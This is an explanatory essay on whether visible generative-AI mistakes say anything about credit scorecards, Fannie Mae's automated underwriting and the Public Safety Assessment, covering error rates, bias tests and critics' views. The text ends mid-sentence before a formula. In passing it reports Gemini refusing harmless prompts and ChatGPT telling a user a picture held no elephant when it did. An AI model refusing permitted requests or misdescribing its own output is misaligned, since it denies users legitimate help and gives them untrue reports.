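# From AI's Visible Mistakes to Credit Scoring, Mortgage Approval and Pretrial Risk Assessment

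## Generators, scoring models and the decisions they feed

The term "artificial intelligence" loosely covers at least two kinds of software. Generators, such as chatbots and image makers, produce text or images by imitating patterns in their training data. Scoring models turn facts about a person into a number that estimates the chance of an outcome, such as default on a loan or rearrest before trial. Lenders have relied on scoring models for decades, and many American courts now consult them too.

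Generators make mistakes that anyone can recognise, such as a hand with seven fingers, or the recipe in Janelle Shane's *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* that lists a "6 tablespoon electric mixer" as an ingredient. A wrong credit or risk score is harder to spot because it looks like any other number. Some writers therefore treat the visible mistakes as a warning about decisions on loans and pretrial release. Others answer that the technologies differ too much for the warning to apply. To judge between these views, readers need to know something about how each kind of software works and who acts on its output.

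### How a generator works

A text generator works one word at a time (strictly, one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one). Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. After "The bank refused the", it might give "loan" a probability of 0.55, "application" 0.20, "merger" 0.03, and tiny values to thousands of others. The program draws one word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

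p(w1, …, wn) = p(w1) × p(w2 | w1) × … × p(wn | w1, …, wn−1)

where the upright bar means "given". Because each word is a draw, the same request can produce different answers on different occasions.

The probabilities come from training on a large body of text. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, single out self-supervision as the most distinctive feature of this training. The program hides words in existing text and the model predicts them. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. Shane describes a small version that worked letter by letter on a collection of knock-knock jokes. At first it produced random characters. After each comparison with real jokes, the training procedure adjusted the model slightly, and within minutes the output reliably opened with "Knock Knock / Who's There?". For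 a while, nearly every joke also ended with the same punchline, taken from a joke about a cow with no lips. Today's chatbots are far larger and go through further training, some of it on human feedback, but Wang and colleagues point out that these later stages modify a general-purpose model that already exists.

Image generators learn a distribution over pictures. *Generative Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the common diffusion method, in which training gradually corrupts real images with random noise and the model learns to reverse the corruption. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the learned steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, explains that matching the full distribution of images directly would be very hard, whereas learning the small moves along a path from noise to data is manageable. For both text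 and images, the basic training pushes output towards resemblance to the data, without checking whether a sentence is true.

### How a scoring model works

A scoring model has one task. Its developers collect past cases in which they know the outcome, then fit a formula that reproduces those outcomes from the facts available at the time of the decision. The classic formula is logistic regression:

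p = 1 / (1 + e^-(a + b1x1 + b2x2 + ...))

Here p is the estimated chance of the outcome, each x is a fact about the person, each b is the weight on that fact, and a is a starting value. The sum in the brackets can be any number, and the rest of the formula converts it to a value between 0 and 1. A sum of zero gives 50%.

Lenders usually convert the result into points. In a common convention, 600 points means odds of 50 to 1 that the borrower will repay, and every additional 20 points doubles those odds. The documentation for the scorecard software toad uses this scale as its example. The invented scorecard below uses the same scale, with p as the chance of default.

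| Fact about the applicant | Weight in the formula | Points | One applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.53 | 560 | 560 |
| Late payments in the past two years | 0.69 each | −20 each | two: −40 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 1.39 × share | −4 per tenth | half: −20 |
| Years of credit history | −0.07 each | +2 each | ten: +20 |
| Total | | | 520 |

For this applicant the sum in the formula is −2.53 + 1.38 + 0.70 − 0.70 = −1.15, so p = 1 / (1 + e^1.15), or about 24%. The points give the same result, because 520 is 80 points below 600, which halves the odds of 50 to 1 four times, to roughly 3 to 1.

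To turn a score into a decision, the lender picks a cutoff, the score at which the decision changes. Suppose the lender earns $1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $6,000 on a default. It breaks even at six repaid loans for every default, which corresponds to about 539 points, so it sets the cutoff at 540 and refuses this applicant. With one late payment instead of two, the same person would score 540 and get the loan. A lender with different margins would set a different cutoff. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) treats the cutoff as an expression of the lender's risk preference and illustrates it with a small card that flags borrowers whose estimated risk exceeds 10%.

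Real scorecards take more steps to build. In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) built two scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, defining default as a payment more than 90 days overdue. They sorted each fact about a borrower into bands and gave each band a "weight of evidence", which is the logarithm of a ratio: the share of all repayers who fall in the band divided by the share of all defaulters who do. They then fitted a logistic regression to those values and converted it to points. On the scorecard whose bands they drew by hand, a borrower with no payments 30 to 59 days late gains 8 points, and one with two or more loses 29. Every 20 points doubles the odds of repayment, so this 37-point gap alone changes them by a factor of about 3.6. A monthly income of 10,000 or more adds only 5 points.

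People made many of the choices behind these cards. Poretschkin and Naeven left out age and number of dependents for ethical reasons, and required most inputs to move the score in only one direction. The handmade card still performed almost as well as one whose bands and inputs an algorithm had selected. Either card would rank a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer about 85% of the time.

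Newer models can be more complex. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, allow the effect of one fact to depend on others, so heavy card use might count for more in someone with recent missed payments. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) contrasts them with the conventional scorecard, where an analyst can trace a refusal to the points for each characteristic. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that European Central Bank supervisors held workshops in 2025 with 13 banks that used AI and found mainly tree-based models in credit scoring. None of the 13 told the supervisors that it used generative AI for credit scoring, and the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) lists development time, cost and trustworthiness among their reasons. The sample is small and the findings rely on the banks'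 own accounts. Elsewhere, plain scorecards remain in wide use, and at least one major pretrial tool is just a table of points.

### Three decisions

Credit scoring is the broadest of the three uses. *What is a credit score?*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), defines a score as a prediction of credit behaviour, such as how likely a person is to repay on time, based on that person's credit reports. The CFPB's *Understanding credit scores* attributes 35% of the FICO score, a long-established American brand, to payment history, 30% to total debt, and the rest to the length of the credit history, new credit and types of credit. Lenders use scores to approve or refuse applications and to set interest rates and credit limits. The score's role in the decision varies. At the banks in the ECB workshops, AI models supported human decisions on most credit but often decided small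 retail loans automatically. In some cases the "human in the loop" only explained the decision to customers who asked.

In the United States, lenders often sell their mortgages to Fannie Mae, one of two large government-sponsored buyers, and submit applications to its automated underwriting program, Desktop Underwriter. Schwartz and Threadgill (2024), in *Enhancing the Credit Risk Assessment to Provide Greater Certainty in Lending*, explain that the program weighs the borrower's finances and credit history together with the loan terms and the property. It returns Approve/Eligible when strengths sufficiently offset the risks, and otherwise may return Approve/Ineligible or Refer with Caution. Until November 2025, Fannie Mae also required a minimum credit score from an outside company. It now relies on its own risk model, according to its *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates*,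 although the loans it buys must still carry an outside score. Since September 2026, every approved lender has been able to use either Classic FICO or a newer rival, VantageScore 4.0, for that score, according to the Federal Housing Finance Agency's *Credit Scores* (2026).

Formally, the program only advises, and Fannie Mae's guide for lenders leaves the lender to assess the risk and approve or decline the application. But the recommendation carries more weight than ordinary advice because it affects whether the lender can sell the loan.

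Pretrial risk assessment concerns people who have been arrested but not yet convicted. A judge must decide whether to release them until trial, and on what conditions. One widely used tool is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed from about 750,000 cases. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide. The PSA uses nine factors covering age, the current charge, criminal record and past court attendance to estimate how likely a person is to miss a court date, to be arrested again and to be arrested for a violent offense.

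Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the full points tables, so anyone can calculate a score by hand. A 21-year-old might face a non-violent charge with another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date in the past two years. On the new-arrest scale, age adds 2 points, the pending charge 3, the conviction 1 and the missed date 1, for a total of 7, which converts to a score of 5 out of 6. A 23-year-old with the same record would get no points for age and score 4. On the separate scale for missing court, both would score 4, and neither would receive the "violence flag".

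The PSA makes no recommendation about release. According to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, each locality writes its own table linking scores to release conditions, and the judge, who also sees the evidence and hears argument, always makes the final decision. By contrast, *How well does CJA's pretrial release assessment work?* (Kitzmiller and Gewirtz, 2025) describes New York City's assessment as an eight-factor score that guides a recommendation on release. The formula for COMPAS, the commercial risk tool that the news organisation ProPublica analysed in 2016, is secret, unlike the PSA's.

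### Counting errors

Scoring models estimate probabilities, so even a good one will be wrong about many people. Statisticians describe these errors with a few rates that are easy to confuse. Suppose a tool scores 100 people, a court releases them all, and police rearrest 20 within two years.

| | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as higher risk | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Labelled low risk | 5 | 70 | 75 |
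| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the group that has the predicted outcome, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share flagged among people who were not rearrested, here 10 of 80, or 12.5%. The false negative rate is the share labeled low-risk among people who were rearrested, here 5 of 20, or 25%. Positive predictive value is the share rearrested among people the tool flagged, here 15 of 25, or 60%.

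The same ten mistaken flags are 12.5% of the people who were not rearrested and 40% of the people flagged. Both figures are correct, but how good the tool looks depends heavily on which one a critic or vendor quotes. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The tool classified 85 people correctly, but a rule that labelled everybody low risk would have been right about 80 and identified none of those later rearrested. Moving the cutoff does not solve the problem, because a stricter standard for flagging people produces fewer false positives but more false negatives.

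In lending, the model predicts default, and applicants it flags are usually refused. A false positive is then an applicant who would have repaid but was refused the loan, and a false negative is a borrower who got the loan and defaulted.

### Low and high stakes

A use is low-stakes or high-stakes depending on how much harm an error does, whom it harms and whether anyone can undo it. If a picture for a birthday card shows a hand with seven fingers, the user loses a few seconds asking for another.

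A mistaken credit refusal harms the applicant, who did not choose the model and may never learn how it works. The CFPB's *The impact of differences between consumer and creditor purchased credit scores* notes that a bad score can mean much less access to credit and much higher borrowing costs. The applicant may be able to try another lender or correct an error in the file, but the house they wanted may have gone to another buyer by then. The opposite mistake, a loan to someone who defaults, costs the lender money and can damage the borrower's credit record.

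Mistaken detention is harder still to repair, because nobody can give back time in jail. *Public safety assessment* reports that pretrial detention is associated with a higher likelihood of conviction and longer terms of incarceration, and that it can destabilise families. This association does not prove that detention causes convictions, since judges may detain people with weaker defences. But detention could plausibly lead to convictions by pushing defendants to plead guilty. Arnold Ventures, which has an interest in promoting its own tool, describes defendants who plead guilty to crimes they may not have committed so that they can return to work and family. Mistaken release also has victims when the person released goes on to commit a violent crime.

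The stakes depend on what the software is used for, not on its type. Wang and colleagues observe that people can use the same generative model for children's stories, legal documents or lending decisions. An invented detail may be harmless in a story but serious in a court filing, and when a language model judges loan applications, the stakes are those of lending.

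## The argument from visible errors to hidden ones

Janelle Shane, an optics researcher who has blogged about the odd output of neural networks since 2016, gives the clearest version of the argument. In a passage of her 2019 book that appears in Outlook Business' *The weird world of AI*, she writes that an AI drawing a cat or writing a joke makes "the same sorts of mistakes" as one reading fingerprints or sorting medical images, but anybody can spot the mistake when a cat has six legs.

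In a 2019 Gizmodo interview, *What Makes AI So Weird, Good, and Evil*, she describes Stanford researchers who trained a model to recognise skin cancer in photographs. Many of the training pictures included a ruler for scale, and the researchers found that the model was responding to rulers instead of tumours. Training favours any pattern that helps to reproduce the examples, whether or not the developers intended it. The result may be an extra pair of legs in a drawing or, in medicine, a plausible diagnosis reached for a bad reason.

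Shane thinks the same thing can happen in lending. She warns in the Gizmodo interview that a model can still reproduce past discrimination when race is left out of the data, because postcode and college can carry information about race and so act as proxies for it.

A VentureBeat interviewer asked Shane whether engineers can tell when their own, more serious systems go wrong. She replied that absurd examples help because they are not "deep into the statistics of handing out loans" and involve "something that we all can kind of see". She said that the same limitations recur, and that the question is whether developers look closely enough to catch them.

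Shane never lays the argument out in steps, but her remarks amount to this:

1. Generators and the models behind decisions on loans and release fail for the same reasons.
2. People can see a generator's failures, but they cannot see a decision system's.
3. The hidden failures cost more.
4. Visible failures are therefore grounds for testing decision systems.

The first premise is the most disputed. For example, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that generative and predictive tools are different technologies.

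The second is true of single decisions, and lenders and courts also rarely learn how the people they refused or detained would have behaved. But errors that are invisible in single decisions can show up across many. Suppose a model refuses 30% of applicants from one group and 33% of applicants from another whose applications are otherwise identical. No single refusal would look odd, but in a test with 5,000 applications from each group, the second group would receive about 150 more refusals, a gap that chance alone would very rarely produce. In the VentureBeat interview, Shane proposes such a test, which would be impossible with a human loan officer. She suggests giving the algorithm 10,000 loan applications and looking for trends.

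A review of Shane's book in Physics World (2020) illustrates the third premise by contrasting simulated robots that fall over instead of walking, which are funny, with hiring algorithms that reject women, which are not. The reviewer traces both to the same tendency to take shortcuts. The premise holds only for typical uses, however. In a later interview, Scientific American's *Please Don't Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous*, Shane mentions AI-generated guides to wild mushrooms that contain dangerous advice, which can kill a reader who does not recognise the mistake.

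### A modest conclusion and a stronger one

The fourth step gives a reason to test decision systems but leaves open what the tests will find. It does not show that the systems are biased, or that lenders and courts should not use them.

Scrapping a model requires much stronger evidence than testing it. Suppose a lender thinks there is a 5% chance that its model has a fault that would wrongly refuse 400 creditworthy applicants a year, costing each $1,000. The expected harm is 0.05 × 400 × $1,000, or $20,000 a year. If a $10,000 test would reliably find the fault and the lender would then fix it, the test is worth its price, even though the model is probably sound. Scrapping the model on the same evidence would make little sense, because the lender would first need good reason to believe the fault existed and a better way of making the decisions.

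If an image generator draws a cat with six legs, a regulator learns almost nothing about whether a particular bank's scorecard is fair, because the generator would have made the same mistake either way. At most, the mistake supports a general expectation that models trained on past data will pick up patterns their makers did not intend. That expectation may be enough to justify an inexpensive check.

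Shane sometimes goes further. In her book, she describes the algorithms that decide on parole, loans and job applications as "not impartial" and says they can be as prejudiced as the people they replace, or more so. Her evidence for this is more direct than the cat examples, and includes an account of a biased parole tool. In the VentureBeat interview, she also cites a recruiting tool that Amazon decided not to use because its engineers found it so hard to stop the tool discriminating. But her practical demand is modest. She wants some standardised process for vetting such algorithms, and she worries most about companies that publish no figures on bias.

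The argument also does not show that a system without visible errors is free of hidden ones. Image generators draw far fewer six-legged cats than they did in 2019, and Shane told Scientific American that further training had removed much of the "surface nastiness" from chatbots, but that the bias in the underlying data remained and researchers could still measure it. If she is right, a generator can stop making embarrassing mistakes without becoming fair, so it should still be tested.

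### The Playground AI portrait

Some visible AI errors, such as a six-legged cat, are absurd but not unfair to anyone. The errors that people most often connect with loans and jobs involve race. In July 2023 Rona Wang, a 24-year-old Asian American graduate of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uploaded a selfie to an image tool called Playground AI and asked for a professional LinkedIn photo. The tool returned almost the same picture, but gave her paler skin and blue eyes.

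Wang told The Boston Globe that the result might have been a blip and that she did not want to conclude that the AI was racist (*An MIT student asked AI to make her headshot more 'professional.'*, 2023). But she wondered whether AI would lean towards people who looked white if an employer used it to select the most "professional" candidates.

Suhail Doshi, Playground AI's founder and chief executive, replied to Wang within two hours of her post. He wrote that the models were not "instructable like that" and would "pick any generic thing" based on the prompt, and that the company was displeased and hoped to solve the problem. When the Globe later sent him questions, he asked in reply whether he should conclude that a die was biased towards 1 if he rolled it once and got a 1.

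Doshi was right that a single roll of a die can't establish a pattern. One portrait can show that something went wrong for Wang, but not how often the tool makes this mistake or whom it affects. Bias is a matter of rates, even when an individual error is obvious. But his first answer undercuts the comparison to a die, because a fair die doesn't favor any face. If a tool falls back on a generic professional, and that professional is white, the mistake will keep happening, mainly to people who are not white.

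The programmer Dan Luu, in *A discussion of discussions on AI bias* (2024), responded by repeating the test. Luu, who is of Vietnamese descent, gave Playground AI his profile photo with Wang's prompt, changing only "girl" to "man". In one batch of four portraits, three looked European and one was ambiguous. In another batch, none looked East or Southeast Asian. When he used a darker summer photo, the tool mostly produced South Asian or African faces and never a Vietnamese one.

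Luu also reports a trial by another user, Rob Ricci, who asked for LinkedIn pictures of professors in seven subjects, from computer science to nursing. Only one or two of the 28 people pictured were not white. If each image independently had a one-in-four chance of showing a non-white professor, the probability of getting two or fewer would be less than 2%. These trials were informal. Users chose the prompts and judged ethnicity by eye, and images from the same prompt may resemble one another. Still, the trials meet Doshi's request for more than one roll.

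*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) tested newer portrait editors more systematically and found lighter skin in 62–71% of edited images, depending on the editor. The rate was 72–75% for Indian and Black portraits, 54% for East Asian portraits and 44% for White portraits. The editors changed the apparent race of 14% of Indian subjects and 1% of White subjects. Since even White portraits often came out lighter, some of the effect may be a general tendency to brighten images, but that would not explain the gaps between groups.

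*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found that most models carried out the requested edits about equally well across genders and skin tones, with no sign that they followed stereotypically male instructions better for men. But the models made more unrequested changes to pictures of men, and on one of the two photo collections they did worst with dark-skinned men. Wang complained about an unrequested change, so the measure of unrequested changes is the relevant one. A lender's test could miss a problem in the same way, by measuring something the model happens to do well.

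### An old problem made visible

Many people who discussed Wang's portrait online denied that anything had gone wrong. A common defence was that the result was expected because most stock photos of professionals show white people. Luu compares this to a garage's chatbot that books an oil change when a customer asks for a tyre change, because oil changes are the most common appointment. That may correctly explain the error, but the software is still broken.

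He found much less of this denial about ordinary software. In three Reddit threads about autocorrect, only two of 255 comments denied that a wrong correction was a bug, and the same person wrote both. With generative AI, he writes, it is not unusual for half the commenters to deny the error. The comparison is rough, but it complicates the second premise, because people can see a changed face and still disagree about whether it is an error.

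Luu argues more broadly that programmers have built this kind of bias into software for as long as there has been automation, and that machine learning has made it "legible" to the public. One of his examples is Brotli, a widely used compression program with 120 built-in text transformations. Some add English fragments such as "of the", and none serves any other human language. Web forms have rejected his mother's maiden name as too short. When he put his own Vietnamese name in the title of his blog, the site vanished from Google searches outside Vietnam. People are more likely to share a portrait with the wrong face than a news story about a compression dictionary, because the portrait needs no explanation.

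Much of this rests on Luu's own experience, and he offers no count of biased software before and after machine learning. If he is right, the first premise needs revising, because the common cause would be less the technology than companies releasing software without checking how it treats people unlike its makers. In a comment appended to Luu's post, the programmer Yossi Kreinin argues that companies leave bugs alone unless the market or the government forces them to act, and that bugs mainly affecting small groups rarely create that pressure. On this view, a plain table of points could be as unfair as a neural network, and objections about the differences between technologies would be somewhat weaker.

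Yet the American government does force lenders to act. In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) note that these lenders have had a legal duty not to discriminate for nearly 50 years and have used algorithms for most of that time. They describe lenders' compliance programmes as probably the longest-running example of algorithmic fairness in practice. A lender with a good programme already has stronger reasons to test its scores than AI's visible mistakes could provide, so the argument from those mistakes is more useful where nobody is required to check.

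### Gemini and its opposite lessons for lending

In February 2024 Google let its chatbot Gemini create pictures of people. Users soon found that it produced racially diverse Nazis, a female pope and a black George Washington, and that it sometimes refused to draw white people. Google suspended the feature three weeks after launch. Chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff that some responses had "shown bias" and were completely unacceptable, according to 9to5Google's *Sundar Pichai addresses Gemini’s ‘unacceptable’ errors and ‘at scale’ fixes*.

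Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since users around the world might ask for a football player or someone walking a dog. The tuning failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. Separately, the model became too cautious and refused harmless prompts.

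Playground AI's tool apparently defaulted to a typical face from its data, and Gemini's errors came from an attempt to correct that tendency. Developers can also adjust scoring models, so critics had some reason to ask how similar corrections might affect lending. They reached very different answers.

In *Google's mistake with Gemini* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil blamed the mistake on the belief that a company can apply fairness "at scale". She argued that fairness depends on context. People may accept a FICO score as a fair basis for the interest rate on a loan, but using the same score to decide how many weeks of unemployment insurance someone receives is a very different matter. It follows that testing a score's fairness in mortgage lending would not settle whether a landlord or an employer may use it.

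Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team before the company fired her, blamed the errors on poor planning. In an article for Time, she argued that developers should work out in advance who will use or misuse a system, for what purposes and in what contexts. They should then look for likely errors in each context, especially errors that disproportionately affect groups subject to discrimination. She thought Google had largely done the second step, since it foresaw that the model would show too many white people, but had neglected foreseeable uses such as historical scenes. Mitchell was not writing about loans, but a lender who followed her method would check a score's errors separately for each use.

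Conservative critics took Gemini as a warning about attempts to correct bias. William Jacobson and Kemberlee Kaye, in an opinion piece reprinted as Legal Insurrection's *Google’s Gemini AI Is Just The Tip Of The ‘Discrimination By Algorithm’*, argued that "bias-free" rules lead companies to build in preferences for some groups. They said that someone refused a job or a loan might have lost out to such an algorithm and would almost never be able to prove it. Like Shane, they infer a hidden and more serious failure in decision systems from a visible one in a generator, but they attribute both to deliberate correction by developers. Their main example outside image generation is a LinkedIn recruiting feature, and they identify no lender that builds in such preferences.

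The lawyer Stewart Baker made the fullest version of this case in October 2022, before Gemini existed. In *Stealth Quotas*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, he attacked a White House blueprint for AI and a privacy bill that covered credit, among other things. He read both as requiring companies to remove any disparity that harmed a protected group, even one with a legitimate explanation. He argued that developers cannot explain a machine-learning model's results, and so cannot separate legitimate factors from illegitimate ones. They can only train the model on data that depict an equal world or penalise it for unequal results, and he regards both as quotas. This happens before a bank buys the model, so neither the bank nor a rejected mortgage applicant would notice.

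Baker's point about hidden adjustments is fair, but the claim that quotas are the only remedy assumes that nobody can inspect the models. The developers of a points-based scorecard can examine a suspicious input and remove it. The legal threat also receded, and neither the earlier bill nor its 2024 successor became law. Baker warned in Legal Insurrection's *ALERT* (2024) that the successor would impose quotas "everywhere", but he soon reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Stealth quotas take a big step back in Congress* that a new draft had dropped much of the language he objected to.

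Federal policy on generators later moved towards the conservative critics' position. A 2025 executive order requires AI companies with federal contracts to prove that their language models are free of "ideological biases" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. The digital rights group EFF calls this censorship. The order does not regulate credit scores.

Shane and the conservative critics could agree on paired testing, because submitting applications that are identical except for race can reveal a preference in either direction. They might well disagree about what counts as passing. A lender that applies one 540-point cutoff to everyone and keeps race out of the score would pass the paired test and still approve fewer applicants from a group with lower average scores. Baker would generally leave that result alone, but he reads the 2022 bill as one that would have required the lender to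 reduce the gap.

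## Whether generators and scoring models fail for the same reasons

The argument from visible errors depends on generators and scoring models failing for the same reasons. Both come from a training procedure that adjusts a formula until it reproduces past examples. Wang and colleagues note that even self-supervision is technically supervised learning, with the hidden words as the right answers. But the two kinds of model learn from very different data and produce very different things, so only some failures can occur in both.

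### Shane's four warning signs

Shane's book lists four signs that an AI project is likely to fail: the problem is too hard, the developers misunderstood the problem, the software can take shortcuts, or the data are flawed. Her running example is a start-up whose software picks promising job candidates from short video interviews.

Judging candidates from a video is very hard because it depends on tone, jokes and culture. Predicting repayment is a narrower task, and an applicant's past payments bear directly on it. The scorecards that Poretschkin and Naeven built did far better than guessing. Pretrial prediction looks harder. In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) write that evidence suggests the tools are only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Low accuracy alone does not settle whether courts should use a tool, since even a weak one might do better than an unaided judge.

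The software at Shane's start-up finds the candidates who most resemble the people managers liked in the past, but the start-up thinks it finds the best candidates. Developers of scoring models can make a similar mistake. Wang and colleagues say predictive models are very sensitive to the exact task in their training data, and cite systems that failed because developers had trained them for a slightly different task from the intended one. For example, a court wants to know whether a defendant is dangerous, but the available data record arrests, which also depend on policing.

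Narayanan and Kapoor describe how Allstate wanted to use predictive AI to set insurance rates in Maryland in 2013, so that it could earn more without losing too many customers. Its model produced a "suckers list" of customers facing steep increases, and people over 62 were heavily overrepresented on it. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that older customers may shop around less and that the model picked up on this, which would mean it was serving the company's goal. Maryland rejected the plan as discriminatory, but Narayanan and Kapoor report that Allstate uses the tool in at least ten other states.

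Shortcuts are Shane's favourite subject. She found that a Microsoft image-recognition product tagged sheep in photographs of empty green fields. When she showed it sheep in cars, it tended to label them as dogs or cats. She guesses that most sheep in the training pictures stood in grass, so the software had learned to detect the grass. The skin-cancer model that responded to rulers had the same kind of fault. In *Watch the Distinguished Speaker Series with Janelle Shane talk and QA*, Shane also describes a model that identified a fish, the tench, by human fingers, because anglers like to pose with their tench. Researchers at the University of Tübingen discovered this shortcut by having the program highlight the parts of the picture that mattered most.

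These three systems are classifiers, not generators. Much like a scoring model, they learn from labelled examples to predict a label. They are therefore better evidence about scoring models than an image generator's mistake, such as a six-legged cat, but they lend less support to an argument that starts from generators.

Even so, a photograph contains far more accidental clues than a loan application. A plain scorecard cannot respond to a ruler, because it can take shortcuts only through its listed facts, such as postcode. A tree-based model with hundreds of inputs has more room for hidden shortcuts. Any scoring model can also learn a pattern that later stops working. For example, data from years of rising house prices might show that heavily indebted homeowners rarely defaulted, because they could sell at a profit. That pattern would fail when prices fell, just as grass failed as a sign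 of sheep.

Flawed data, the last of Shane's four signs, can damage any model that learns from examples. She thinks the other three signs usually point to problems with data too. In lending and bail, much depends on what the examples record.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is a mistake to compare generators and scoring models at all. In Princeton Engineering's *'AI Snake Oil'*, an interview about their book, Narayanan says that ChatGPT has "very little in common" with the AI a bank might use to calculate a credit score. The book compares "AI" to the word "vehicle" in a language that has no other word for bicycles, lorries and spacecraft. Speakers would argue about whether vehicles harm the environment, with one side thinking of bicycles and the other of lorries. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) similarly argues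 that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and that grouping them together helps to sell them.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that generative and predictive AI differ in how they work, who uses them and for what, and how they fail. They write that generative AI has improved quickly, while predictive AI relies on decades-old tools and "often does not work at all". In one of their cases, an algorithm estimated that an 85-year-old patient would be ready to leave care in 17 days. Her insurer stopped paying on schedule, although she was still in severe pain and could not push a walker without help.

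They think prediction will stay limited because important facts about people are missing from the data. They imagine three defendants who receive the same risk score because they have the same age, number of past offences and family history. One is deeply remorseful, another is innocent, and the third intends to offend again. No formula can separate them using only those facts. Suppose a perfectly accurate score gives each of 100 defendants a 20% chance of rearrest. If a court releases them all, about 20 will be rearrested, and if it detains them all, it will detain about 80 who would not have been rearrested. Better software cannot reduce either number without more information, and some relevant events, such as losing a job next spring, have not happened yet.

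People can also change their behaviour in response to a score, a problem that strange pictures from an image generator don't reveal. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a plan to give kidneys first to the patients expected to live longest after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed when they were young would have had a better chance of a transplant, so the plan would have weakened the incentive to look after failing kidneys, and its designers dropped it.

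Kapoor and Narayanan have continued to expect rapid progress from the newest AI since the book appeared. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society while remaining tools under human control. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones such as original research. Neither trend removes the problem of the three defendants, because even a far more capable model cannot use a fact that nobody recorded.

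The objection rules out any simple inference from one technology to the other, so a lender cannot judge its scorecard by how well or badly chatbots perform. But the claim that the two fail in entirely different ways goes too far, because systems that work differently can still fail for the same reason. In Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation of the Allstate case, a model exploits a pattern that nobody meant it to use. This resembles the failures described in Shane's book.

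They also share her practical concern. Narayanan complains that generators get the headlines while predictive AI is "invisibly making massively consequential decisions" about people's lives. He would examine predictive systems because of their own record, even if no chatbot had ever made a mistake.

### Six kinds of failure

The inference from generators to scoring models is stronger for some failures than for others.

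| Failure | Cause in a generator | Counterpart in a scoring model | Does the inference hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Training favours plausible text without checking its truth | None, though the input may contain false records | No |
| Absurd objects | The model imitates surface patterns, or parts of the system do not check each other | A strange score for someone unlike the people in the training data | Weakly |
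| Defaulting to the majority | Settings favour the likeliest kind of output | A cutoff turns a small gap in risk into a large gap in approvals | Partly: the arithmetic is similar, but the cause differs |
| Learned stereotypes | The training data link jobs or traits with particular groups | Proxies carry weight because of biased decisions or records | Yes for models that copy decisions, less so for models that predict outcomes |
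| Shortcuts | An accidental pattern helps to reproduce the examples | An input predicts the outcome for a passing or irrelevant reason | Yes, especially for models with many inputs |
| Over-correction | Developers' instructions apply where they make no sense | An adjustment for group differences overshoots | Only if the developers made such an adjustment |

A credit scorecard calculates a score from the data in an applicant's file, so it cannot invent a missed payment the way a chatbot can invent a court case. The file may include someone else's missed payment, but that is a record-keeping error, and chatbots' inventions are no evidence of how often such errors happen. Invented facts become a risk in lending only when the lender uses a language model to read or summarise applications.

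Generators produce absurd objects for several reasons. When asked to draw a room without an elephant, ChatGPT once produced a picture with an elephant in it and then told the user there was none. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a discussion with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, Narayanan explains that the chatbot was separate from the image generator and could not see the picture. A scorecard has no such division, but it can produce an absurd result for an unusual person. On the invented scorecard from the opening section, an applicant with sixty years of history, six recent late payments and no card debt would score 560, above the cutoff of 540, because the long history would cancel out every late payment. Lenders can prevent this by sorting facts into bands, as Poretschkin and Naeven did, so that extra years eventually stop earning points.

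Image generators can over-correct dramatically, as Google's Gemini did. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) compared ordinary prompts with controlled ones meant to counter stereotypes. When asked for chief executives, Grok-2 drew no women in ten pictures with the ordinary prompt and only women in ten with the controlled one. Nurses remained entirely female, and the share of women among athletes rose only from 0% to 10%. Ten pictures per prompt is a small sample, but a change from none to all is unlikely to be due to chance.

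Developers of a scoring model can adjust it too, but they can see the effect more easily. Wang and colleagues explain that a predictive model has a defined task and a limited range of inputs, so evaluators can compare its predictions with known outcomes in data withheld from training. A lender can likewise rescore all its past applicants before launching a change, whereas the developer of an image generator cannot try every prompt that users might type.

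### How a majority becomes a default

Suppose 60 of every 100 training pictures of bankers show men. A generator that shows men and women in the same proportions will produce about 60 pictures of men in every 100. One that always chooses the more likely option will produce 100 pictures of men, even though it has learned the correct proportion.

Real image generators usually fall between these extremes. Many have a setting called the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt shapes the picture. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, explain that an unguided model follows its data, and that guidance then pushes the output towards the majority. A simplified version of their formula shows why:

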